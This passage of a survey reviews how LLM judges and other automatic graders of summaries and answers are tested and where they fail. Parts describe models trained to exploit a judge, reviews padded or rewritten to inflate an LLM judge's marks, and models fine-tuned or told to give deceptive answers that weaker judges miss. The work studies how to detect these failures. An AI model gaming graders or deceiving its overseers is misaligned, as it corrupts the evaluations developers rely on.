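| 0 and 4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

One cause is that models favour particular numbers. Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards 2 on both the 0 to 4 scale and the 2 to 6 scale. That is the middle mark on the first scale but the lowest on the second, so the same habit would make the judge look moderate in one test and very severe in the other.

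Fujinuma reduced the effect with contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of each possible mark according to how strongly a smaller model from the same family favours it. If both models share a preference for the number 2, some of it cancels out. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the average correlation across the four scales from 0.39 to 0.44. Fujinuma used human marks to choose the settings separately for each scale, so a developer would need them too. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and larger judges may react less to the numbering.

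Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, instead reversed the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They then subtracted each reversed mark from 6 to convert it back to the normal scale. A judge that follows the descriptions gives an excellent summary 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5. If a judge writes 4 on both scales, the same summary gets 4 on the normal scale and 2 after conversion from the reversed one.

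Judges don't always repeat their own marks even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal scale twice. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed scales from the agreement between the two normal runs. Here are the results for four of their seven judges on *SummEval*:

| Judge | Same mark on a repeat (%) | Same mark on the reversed scale (%) | Loss (points) |
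|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 82 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98 | 81 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 65 | 25 |

Reversing the scale had a much larger effect on Gemma-4-31B than on GPT-5.4. The two look equally robust on the reversed scale, but Gemma was more consistent on the normal scale, where it almost always repeated its marks. The loss shows only how often a judge's marks changed, not whether reversal made the judge stricter or more lenient.

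Consistency was the least affected dimension for six of the seven judges, but the most affected for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a summary against its source. This is compatible with Cong and colleagues' finding that consistency is hard for LLM judges, because each judge may be stable in how it rates whether a claim is supported, even if its ratings differ from those of other judges.

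Averaging the marks from runs with the scale in both directions improved agreement with people for six of the seven judges on *SummEval*, compared with a single run, but it took twice as many runs. Kim and colleagues tested four judges and found no consistent advantage over averaging two runs in the same direction. Most of the benefit may therefore come from averaging, not from reversing the scale.

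### Judges that miss bad work

Many judges give only a yes-or-no verdict, and their leniency can differ sharply between good and bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on the programs and judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid.

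Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This leniency was hard to see in their overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also the largest share of the valid feedback, about 16%.

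Write g for the true share of good outputs, a for the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and b for the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The share of all outputs it accepts is

A = ga + (1 − g)(1 − b).

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.25, the judge's inflation depends on how much bad work there is:

| Truly good (%) | Accepted (%) | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 93 | 3 |
| 50 | 85 | 35 |
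| 20 | 79 | 59 |

Subtracting a constant can't correct this judge, because its inflation is small for a good model and very large for a bad one. But if a and b are known, the equation can be solved for the true share:

g = (A + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of a model's summaries. The true share of good ones is then

(0.85 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 50%.

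The result is sensitive to small errors because the denominator is only 0.20. If the judge catches 30% of bad summaries instead of 25%, the result is 60%, and if it catches 20%, the result is 33%. Estimating b well requires plenty of bad examples, but if only 7.5% of outputs are bad, 100 labelled outputs will include only about seven or eight bad ones.

Jain and colleagues used a regression based on the same equation to estimate the rates for all judges and models together. When the regression had human labels for five models, its largest error in estimating the remaining model's share of valid feedback averaged 1.2 percentage points. With only the judges' verdicts and no human labels, the error was 15.8 points.

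Jain and colleagues also tried combining the judges' votes. A simple majority of the 14 judges had a maximum error of 4.8 points, after repairs to verdicts in the wrong format. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points, but they needed the human labels to choose that threshold. All 14 judges accepted the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, so voting could not detect it.

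The correction assumes that a judge's a and b stay the same from one model to the next. Training against the judge can break this assumption, as it did in Zhou's experiment, where wrong answers became more convincing to an unchanged judge. Suppose half of a model's summaries are good before and after training, but training makes the bad ones harder to spot, so b falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The judge now accepts 90% of the summaries. With the old value of b, the correction estimates that 75% are good, an apparent improvement of 25 points with no change in quality. Avoiding this error requires new human labels for the trained model's output.

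Contested labels weaken the correction further, because a and b no longer have a single value. Suppose readers agree on 80 of 100 summaries but dispute the other 20, which mention the cost of a bridge and omit the closure of a ferry:

| Readers' view | Summaries | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 38 |
| Disputed | 20 | 17 |
| Bad | 40 | 30 |

The judge accepts 85 of the 100 summaries. If the person labelling them counts the disputed summaries as good, the judge accepts 55 of the 60 good summaries (a = 55/60) and rejects 10 of the 40 bad ones (b = 10/40), and the correction gives a true share of 60%. If the labeller counts the disputed summaries as bad, a is 38/40 and b is 13/60, and the correction gives 40%. The correction reproduces the labeller's standard in both cases, so it can't help decide between the two standards.

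Jain and colleagues chose a task where validity is relatively objective and left for future work tasks on which human judges disagree. They suggest adding a model of the labellers' disagreement to the regression. That could show how uncertain the estimated share is, but someone would still have to decide whether a summary that omits the ferry closure counts as good.

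## Testing a grader against people who disagree

When readers disagree about a summary, researchers usually average their marks and test how closely a grader agrees with the average. If half the readers give a summary 5 and the other half give it 1, the average is 3. A grader that gives it 3 then matches the average even though no reader gave that mark, while one that gives it 5 appears to be two points off even though half the readers agree with it.

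Averaging readers' scores makes sense if they judge summaries by the same standard and differ only through random error, but less sense if they want different things from a summary. The test's result also depends on whether researchers compare whole systems or single summaries.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

*A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) sets out the two usual calculations. Let x_ij be the judge's mark for system j's summary of article i, and z_ij the human mark for the same summary.

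- System-level agreement averages each system's marks over all articles, then correlates the judge's averages with the human ones.
- Summary-level agreement correlates x_ij with z_ij across the summaries of one article, does the same for every other article, and averages the correlations.

A judge can do well on the first and badly on the second. In this invented example, each cell gives the human mark and then the judge's:

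| | System A | System B | System C | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 | −0.5 |
| Article 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 3, 1 | −0.5 |
| Article 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 1, 4 | −0.5 |
| Average | 4.0, 4.0 | 3.0, 3.3 | 2.0, 3.0 | 1.0 |

The judge puts the three systems in the right order, so its system-level correlation is 1. But its summary-level correlation is −0.5, and on the first two articles it gives the highest mark to the summary that people liked least. Its errors partly cancel when the marks are averaged. Chance also matters, because a judge that ordered three systems at random would get them right one time in six. A convincing system-level test therefore needs many systems as well as many articles.

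System-level agreement is enough for a developer who only wants to know which system is better. But Dai and colleagues note that developers also use automatic scores to filter training data, pick the best of several candidate summaries and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. All three uses depend on the scores of individual summaries. The correlations between ROUGE-1 and expert ratings in *SummEval* were for whole systems, so we can't infer much from them about how well ROUGE would do these jobs.

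The choice of systems also matters. One benchmark that Dai and colleagues describe included models trained for only 250 steps, to ensure a range of quality. Almost any judge can tell a partly trained model from a finished one, so a high correlation on this mix doesn't show that the judge can distinguish between two good systems.

Most of the benchmarks that Dai and colleagues reviewed use news articles, and the results may not carry over to other subjects. They cite Ramprasad and colleagues, who found that automatic scores for faithfulness had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human judgements on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical texts.

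Benchmarks can also use the same word but ask people to judge different things. The consistency score in *SummEval* covers every statement in a summary, while another benchmark leaves out personal and social statements, so an invented personal remark could count as an error in the first but be ignored in the second. The same grader might then agree with one group of raters but not the other.

Dai and colleagues also question who counts as an expert. In most studies of news summaries, the experts are people with experience of summarisation or language-processing research, not people who need the summaries. A doctor and a patient may each find a different summary of the same consultation easy to understand. Few benchmarks test how useful a summary is in practice, for instance by measuring how much editing it needs before someone can send it.

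### How many articles a comparison needs

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, examined how large such tests need to be. They first compared two models, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, on about 10,000 articles from each of three news collections, using ROUGE-1 and BERTScore (which compares the meanings of words as well as the words themselves). Usually, 25 to 50 articles were enough to identify the model that scored higher on the full set.

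They then added GPT-4 and hired people to rank the three models' summaries of 100 articles from each collection. They drew 1,000 samples of 25 and of 50 articles from these rankings. They report that no sample of 50 reversed the overall preference between two models, and conclude that 50 articles are enough to show which model people prefer.

This is reasonable for clear preferences but too optimistic for close ones. On CNN/DailyMail, people preferred StableLM to FlanT5 only 54% of the time. If each of the 100 articles counted as one vote, about one in six random samples of 50 articles would put FlanT5 ahead by chance. The samples all came from the same 100 articles, so they can't show whether 100 new articles would have given the same result. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a preference varies considerably between samples, and leave the question of how many articles are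 needed to measure it to future work.

People's preferences also changed with the question they were asked. Besides ranking the summaries overall, they ranked them as if monitoring the news for important world events, by how well they captured the main details, and by how few unnecessary details they contained. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM beat GPT-4 in only 21% of overall comparisons but in 76% of those about main details. It narrowly beat FlanT5 overall but narrowly lost, 47% to 53%, when people were monitoring world events. Using more articles would make these figures more precise but wouldn't establish which question matters.

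Shaib and colleagues therefore tested automatic graders on each question separately. Three pairs of models, three news collections and four questions make 36 comparisons. For each one, they checked whether the grader picked the same winning model as people did:

| Grader | Correct winner (%) | Out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4, with the same instructions as people | 78 | 28 |
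| BERTScore | 56 | 20 |
| G-Eval, an LLM judge | 44 | 16 |

Tossing a coin would pick the correct winner about 18 times, usually between 15 and 21, so neither BERTScore nor G-Eval did clearly better than chance. ROUGE-1's success doesn't contradict its poor record elsewhere, because the test involved only three models and gave full credit for naming the winner, whether people preferred it 51% or 90% of the time.

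### More than one defensible answer

Changing the question can reveal that readers have different needs, but one reader may also find two answers to the same question defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that the usual test loses this information because it makes each rater choose a single answer.

They trace the problem to two features of the instructions. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out information a rater needs to interpret it, and vague if it doesn't set a clear cutoff. "Is this summary faithful?" can be both, because a rater can't tell from it whether a summary may include a true fact from outside the article or round £11.6 million to "about £12 million".

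Suppose 100 raters answer that question about one summary. Twenty-five would accept only "yes", 35 would accept only "no", and 40 think either answer is defensible. If every rater has to choose one answer, 30 of those 40 choose "yes" and 10 choose "no", so "yes" wins by 55 to 45. If raters can instead tick every answer they find defensible, 65 tick "yes" (25 + 40) and 75 tick "no" (35 + 40), so "no" becomes the more popular answer even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

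Guerdan and colleagues call the set of answers that a rater ticks a response set. They compare four ways of combining the raters' answers:

| Method | What it records | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, majority | The most common choice | Yes |
| Forced choice, shares | The share choosing each answer | Yes 0.55, no 0.45 |
| Response sets, threshold | Every answer ticked by at least a set share of raters | Both at 0.6, only no at 0.7 |
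| Response sets, shares | The share ticking each answer | Yes 0.65, no 0.75 |

Researchers can't recover the last two results from the forced choices alone. Let a be the number of people who chose yes but would also accept no, and b the number who chose no but would also accept yes. The totals for ticking are

yes = 55 + b and no = 45 + a.

In the example, a is 30 and b is 10, but the vote would also be 55 to 45 if a and b were both zero, or if everyone accepted both answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices determine the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do whenever more than one answer seems right. Adding a third option, "either answer is defensible", and telling raters when to use it would meet this condition.

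*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed that treating only one answer as correct can underestimate a model's performance. Suppose a judge matches the majority answer on 70 of 100 items, and 20 of the items have two defensible answers. If all 20 are among the judge's 30 apparent mistakes, it has given a defensible answer on 90 items, so its true score lies between 70 and 90. Knowing which items are disputed narrows the range. If only 12 of the 30 apparent mistakes are on disputed items, the true score is at most 82. This assumes that the majority answer is always defensible and that raters haven't made mistakes.

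### How the usual test can choose the wrong judge

An underestimate would do little harm if it affected every judge equally. But judges can differ in what they do with doubtful cases. Consider two LLM judges, P and Q, that each assess the summary from the example 100 times:

| | Only yes | Only no | Either | Says yes when forced to choose | Ticks yes | Ticks no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
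| Judge P | 25 | 35 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 75 |
| Judge Q | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

Judge P rates each answer defensible as often as people do, but always answers no when forced to choose in a doubtful case. Judge Q never rates both answers defensible, but its forced choices match the human ones exactly, so the usual test, which compares forced choices, would pick Q.

Suppose a news site holds back any summary for which at least 60% of readers would accept "no, it isn't faithful". Based on the human ticks, the figure for this summary is 75%, so the site should hold it back. Judge P's estimate would lead the site to do so, but Judge Q's estimate of 45% would lead it to publish the summary.

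Guerdan and colleagues propose choosing the judge whose shares of ticks are closest to the human raters' shares, measured by the sum of squared differences. Judge P's error is 0, and Judge Q's is (0.65 − 0.55)² + (0.75 − 0.45)² = 0.10. The news site can then set its own policy for doubtful cases, whereas under forced choice the raters have already settled those cases in ways the site can't see.

The researchers tested this on 11 rating tasks, including the relevance and fluency of summaries and the toxicity of online comments. They considered using a judge to decide which outputs to remove and to estimate what share of outputs have some property. For each use, they compared the judge selected by each agreement measure with the best one available. Across nine commercial models, the judge selected by the usual test performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

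That figure is the worst case, not the average. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight models, the largest reported gap was 30%, on the toxicity task. In the same version, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge the fluency of summaries, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

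The main weakness of the experiment is that the human response sets were simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various probabilities that someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the 100-rater example, with "yes" as the positive answer, that probability is 10/45, or 0.22. The judges' response sets were real, because the researchers could ask the models in both formats, ten times per item. On the fluency of summaries, the judges' probabilities ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The researchers tried human values across the range they found for the judges, but people's true values could be different.

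The size of the problem depends on that probability. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, using a suitable measure to compare the share of forced choices each option received worked nearly as well as using response sets. Comparing only the majority answers was worse, even when the probability was small. The researchers also found a way to correct existing data. Having people rate 100 items in both formats gave a good enough estimate of the missing information to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

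The method works for any scale with separate options, but not for continuous scores. For example, a rater could tick both 3 and 4 out of 5 for coherence. Ticking every defensible answer may take raters more effort, and some might tick several to avoid making up their minds. Researchers could check how often that happens by studying real response sets.

### Planting a known fault

Some tests of a grader don't require an agreed score for any summary. An experimenter takes a sound summary, adds a fault that everyone would recognise, and checks whether the grader's mark falls. If the summary of the bridge article gives the cost as £12 million, one altered version might say £21 million and another might leave out the council's approval. People may disagree about whether the original deserves a 3 or a 4, but they should agree that changing the cost made it worse.

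One benchmark that Dai and colleagues list, SummEdits, contains reference summaries edited by language models. It covers news, scholarly articles, meeting transcripts and other kinds of text, and tests whether a grader can classify each summary as faithful or unfaithful. Other benchmarks check whether the grader scores the faithful version of a summary above the unfaithful one.

A fall in the mark doesn't prove that the grader noticed the fault. It may dislike any edit, or it may give a different mark each time it reads the same text. An experimenter can allow for both by marking the original twice and by including harmless changes of wording. With invented results for two judges, the table shows how many of 100 summaries received a lower mark:

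| Change to the summary | Judge J | Judge K |
|---|---|---|
| None, marked a second time | 12 | 12 |
| Harmless rewording | 15 | 55 |
| Changed number | 70 | 70 |
| Main point deleted | 40 | 75 |

The judges look equally good at detecting changed numbers, but Judge K also lowers its mark for most harmless edits. It lowers its mark only 15 more times for changed numbers than for harmless edits, compared with 55 more times for Judge J. Judge J is worse at detecting omissions than changed numbers, perhaps because leaving out a point doesn't introduce a false statement.

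The size of the drop in score also matters. If the original 40-word summary is the reference, changing one number lowers its ROUGE-1 score only from 1 to 0.975, but ROUGE would still pass a test that checked only whether the score fell. ROUGE also gives low scores to accurate paraphrases, so a stricter test would compare the altered summary's score with that of an accurate summary in different words.

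Planted faults can test only for problems the experimenter thought of. A real summary might mislead readers by putting a minor detail first, even if all its statements are true. A planted fault can also be unusually easy to spot if it clashes with the rest of the text, for example when a changed total no longer matches the figures beside it. If the original summary came from CNN/DailyMail, it may already have contained errors, so the experimenter has to check it first.

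A grader that catches every planted fault may still have different priorities from readers when it chooses between two accurate summaries. Readers may also disagree about what the main point is, so an experimenter who plants a fault by deleting it should choose something that nearly everyone considers essential.

If the grader's marks serve as a training reward, the experimenter should repeat the test on the trained model's summaries, and read those summaries before choosing the faults.

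### Giving the grader more information

A grader may miss a fault because it has no more information than the model that made it. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) studied the simple remedy of giving the grader privileged information that the model did not have, such as a worked solution, a reference answer, a description of an image or marking guidelines for that particular question.

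On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses, privileged information raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with human preferences from 88.1% to 94.4%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as the larger model without it. On 136 comparisons of answers to difficult mathematics problems, seeing the solution raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with experts by 0.37, to 0.71. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, so judging the reasoning as well improved agreement with the experts somewhat.

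The result closest to summarisation comes from Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 open-ended questions about images. The standard was the average of five people's ratings, and individual raters had a rank correlation of 0.55 with it. Both Gemini models correlated more closely with the average when they had reference answers, image descriptions and guidelines.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model write some of the guidelines from the human ratings of the same questions. This gave the grader indirect access to the opinions it was supposed to match, which makes its win over the human raters less impressive. The reference answers don't have this problem because they came with the dataset. They raised the correlation by more than 0.2, the most of any single kind of information. Human raters also agreed more with the average when they had privileged information, though they gained less than the models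 did.

Privileged information reduced some biases more than others. For each bias, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of the grader's errors that it would have made by following that bias alone:

| Bias | Without privileged information (%) | With privileged information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring longer answers | 73.3 | 63.6 |
| Preferring its own answers | 43.3 | 45.5 |
| Preferring formatted answers | 20.0 | 9.1 |

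They conclude that the information did little to reduce self-preference. Self-preferring errors rose from 43.3% to 45.5% of the grader's errors, but the grader made fewer errors overall, so the number of self-preferring errors may have fallen substantially. For example, the percentages would fit a fall from 13 out of 30 errors to 5 out of 11. If the counts were that small, the change in percentage would be meaningless.

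The grader and the writer of a summary usually both have the article, so privileged information would have to be something else, such as a list of the most important points. Such a list would help a grader that had overlooked the ferry closure. But if a local taxpayer wrote the list, the cost of the bridge might come first, and the grader would then agree more with taxpayers and less with ferry passengers. Extra information can correct a grader's ignorance, but in a dispute about priorities it only makes the grader favour one side.

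More elaborate instructions don't necessarily help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a language model mark a single open-ended answer, using five models and four expert-marked benchmarks. It measured normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the grader's mark and the expert's as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, being one point out is an error of 25%. Unlike a correlation, this measure penalises a grader that is uniformly too generous.

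| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Single rubric: one prompt containing the whole rubric | Largest and most consistent reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points |
| List of items: the criteria as an itemised list | Possibly useful for small models or long lists, but no consistent advantage |
| Criteria decomposition: the criteria split into separate judgements | Consistently worse than simpler methods |
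| Metaprompting: a language model helps write the grading prompt | Poor, often because it added noise or fitted artificial test data too closely |
| DSPy: a program searches for a better prompt | Poor, for the same reasons |

In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default and suggest using automatic graders to replace or assist non-experts in large evaluations.

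The results are a good reason to try the simple method first, but only if the experts' marks are the right target. If experts are evenly divided between 3 and 4 out of 5, a grader's average error can't be lower than half a point, or 12.5% of the scale. Any mark from 3 to 4 achieves that minimum, so we also can't tell from the error whether the grader has detected the disagreement.

### Is disagreement mostly noise?

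If people disagree mainly because they are tired, hurried or careless, all of this may seem unnecessary, because more raters would solve the problem. When errors are random and independent, averaging nine marks cuts the typical error to a third of that for a single mark. Some evidence supports this view. In earlier studies, some raters plainly missed factual mistakes, and majority votes were more reliable than individual ones.

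Repeated ratings can show how much of the disagreement between readers is random and how much comes from stable preferences. The same people judge the same pairs of summaries twice, several weeks apart, without seeing their earlier answers. If the disagreement is entirely random, readers should contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict other readers' choices. If it comes entirely from stable preferences, each reader should make the same choices both times.

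Suppose two readers disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, on average. If each reader also reverses 30 of their own choices when judging the same pairs again, the disagreement looks like noise, and averaging is the right response. If each reverses only 6, noise accounts for about 6/30, or a fifth, of the disagreement. For marks on a scale, researchers can make the same comparison using squared differences, after adjusting for how severely each reader marks. The test needs repeated samples like those in the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues.

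Readers who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, so researchers should leave a long interval before repeating pairs and mix the repeated pairs with new ones. Because a misunderstanding can be as stable as a preference, researchers would also need to ask readers for their reasons.

Less obviously, rating indeterminacy can inflate the test's estimate of noise. In the 100-rater example, suppose each of the 40 people who accept either answer has a 0.75 probability of saying yes each time they have to choose. Each then has a 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% chance of changing their answer on a repeat, so about 15 of the 100 raters would reverse themselves, although none was careless. Two raters picked at random disagree about half the time, so the test would attribute roughly 30% of their disagreement to noise. Letting people tick every defensible answer avoids this error,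 because the same 40 people would tick both answers each time.

LLM judges also need repeated testing. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges were often inconsistent when they scored the same text more than once, and in the worst cases their scores were almost arbitrary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same pairs of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. Their preferences flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and more than 20% of the time on 28% of the tasks. Both are small models, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But if a developer runs a judge like these only once, some of its apparent disagreement with readers will come from its own inconsistency.

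## Scoring summaries without a reference answer

Readers who disagree about which of two summaries is better can usually still tell whether both describe the same article. Peer prediction uses this by scoring a response on how much it reveals about other responses to the same source, so nobody has to judge whether the response is good.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005 to reward people for honest opinions that nobody can verify. Each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to score written text, mainly reviews of research papers.

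### What one summary reveals about another

Mutual information measures how much one thing helps to predict another. Suppose a language model knows only that summary B is about local news, and gives a 5% probability that it mentions a ferry closure. The model then reads summary A, which reports the closure, and the probability rises to 40%. The gain is the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.05, or about 2.1. Doing this for the whole of B and averaging over many pairs of summaries gives

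mutual information = average of log [P(B given A) / P(B)].

If A is no help in predicting B, the two probabilities are equal and the gain is zero.

Under a rule called the data-processing inequality, rewriting a summary without returning to the article can't add information about the article. If A′ is a rewrite of A, and I stands for mutual information, then

I(A′; B) ≤ I(A; B).

Suppose summary A reports the vote on a bridge but not the ferry closure. An editor who hasn't read the article can make A smoother, longer or more flattering, and any of these changes might raise its score from an LLM judge. But the editor has no way to find out that the ferry will close.

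The inequality guarantees that honest summaries score at least as high as any rewrite of them, but false summaries can score equally high. Suppose a model writes "approved" whenever an article says "rejected", and vice versa. The summaries are false, but the mutual information is unchanged because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it.

### Matching summaries to articles

Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a simpler version based on total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A language model acting as critic sees two summaries and says whether they come from the same article. Some pairs do, and others are mismatched. The score is

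share of true pairs accepted + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1.

If the critic accepts 80% of true pairs and 30% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Here is that case beside two others, all with invented numbers:

| Summaries | True pairs accepted (%) | Mismatched pairs accepted (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to each article | 80 | 30 | 0.50 |
| The same, with one stock compliment added to all | 90 | 45 | 0.45 |
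| One flattering text used for every article | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The compliment makes the critic more likely to accept both true and mismatched pairs, so the score falls. When every summary is the same text, the critic can't distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones, so the score is zero however pleasant the text is.

The total variation distance is the highest score that any critic could achieve on these pairs. An imperfect critic therefore tends to underestimate it.

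Robertson and Koyejo chose this measure partly because of a limit on what a sample can establish. With N pairs and no assumptions about how the texts vary, no method based on counting repeated pairs can reliably certify more ordinary mutual information than

log(2kN²),

where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. For 1,000 pairs and k = 20, the limit is 17.5. Yet if each summary identifies its article among a billion equally likely ones, a true pair shares at least log(10⁹), or 20.7. For total variation, the corresponding limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), almost exactly the highest possible value of 1. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that a real critic comes close to the limit.

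### Telling faithful summaries from poor ones

Robertson and Koyejo tested their critic on ten collections of texts, seven of them for summarisation. GPT-4o-mini summarised each text under nearly 30 instructions. Some were to be accurate, and others were to write in a particular style, such as academic or poetic. The rest were to make little effort or to distort the content, for instance by changing facts or hinting at a conspiracy.

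GPT-4o-mini was also the critic and, with a different prompt, an LLM judge that chose the better of two summaries. The table shows the probability that a pair of faithful summaries scores higher than a pair with one faithful summary and one distorted or low-effort summary. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Texts summarised | Critic | Judge with the source text |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
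| News articles (XSum) | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Groups of news articles | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Medical papers | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| US bills | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Reddit stories | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Chat conversations | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Without seeing the source text, the critic did better than the judge on all seven collections. But a test based on pairs suits a critic that scores pairs, whereas Robertson and Koyejo had to convert the judge's choices into win rates first. They also compared the average scores of good and bad summaries. The critic separated the two more clearly than the judge on six collections, but the judge did better on medical papers.

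The labels may also have favoured the critic. Robertson and Koyejo labelled each summary by the instructions its writer received, not by readers' opinions, and counted a style as acceptable if it was meant to preserve information. Poetic and jargon-filled summaries therefore counted as good in the comparison of averages, though many readers would dislike them.

Xu and colleagues compared scores from their method, GEM, with a person's grades. GEM first has GPT-4o rewrite two reviews of the same work in a standard style, so that similar wording counts for less. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, then calculates how much one review helps to predict the other. A variant, GEM-S, also gives Llama the abstract, so a review earns credit only for information that the abstract doesn't provide.

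The grades came from a graduate course, where an instructor gave an A, B or C to each of roughly 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. When GPT-4o marked the reviews directly, its marks had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. One version of ROUGE had a correlation of −0.24. Since GPT-4o agreed best with the instructor, the case for GEM depends more on how well it resists manipulation.

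### Padding, polish and other tricks

To test for manipulation, Xu and colleagues took human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2023. They altered or replaced one review of each paper and scored it against two others. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
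| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama-3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o responded most strongly to deleted sentences, but it gave higher marks to reviews written by another language model that had seen only the abstract. Rephrasing and padding also raised its marks, though only by a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither version of GEM gave higher scores after any of the six changes. GEM's clearest advantage is therefore in detecting fluent reviews by a writer who hasn't read the paper.

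Robertson and Koyejo tried four surface changes on summaries of Reddit stories: altering the case of some letters, changing the formatting, adding a string of X's, and inserting short codes at regular intervals. The critic's figure in the pair test fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. For the judge with the source text, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with the inserted codes and to 0.60 with the altered letters, but hardly changed with the other two. A judge without the source text performed at about chance level, but it had barely separated good summaries from bad ones before the changes, so the changes alone don't explain its poor performance.

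The critic's average score rose by 0.03 to 0.11 under all four changes, although the summaries were no better. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out this kind of score inflation, because it covers one writer altering a summary alone, and here the same kind of change affected both summaries in a pair. Robertson and Koyejo generated some of the added codes from the context, so the codes may have helped the critic match summaries.

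### How weak the judging model can be

An LLM judge has to recognise a good answer, which is difficult if the model that wrote it is more capable. Peer prediction requires less of the judging model, which only has to use one answer to predict another. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested how small the judging model could be. They used questions with answer keys, not summaries, but the responses included written reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

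For each pair of answers to the same question, a predictor calculates

log P(second answer given the first) − log P(second answer),

and the first answer earns the difference. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The predictor, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than the model in training, yet its scores were enough to restore most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters restored less.

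The small predictors were also good at detecting deception. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. In one test, a predictor with 360 million parameters compared two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one told to answer honestly and the other to deceive. It scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions.

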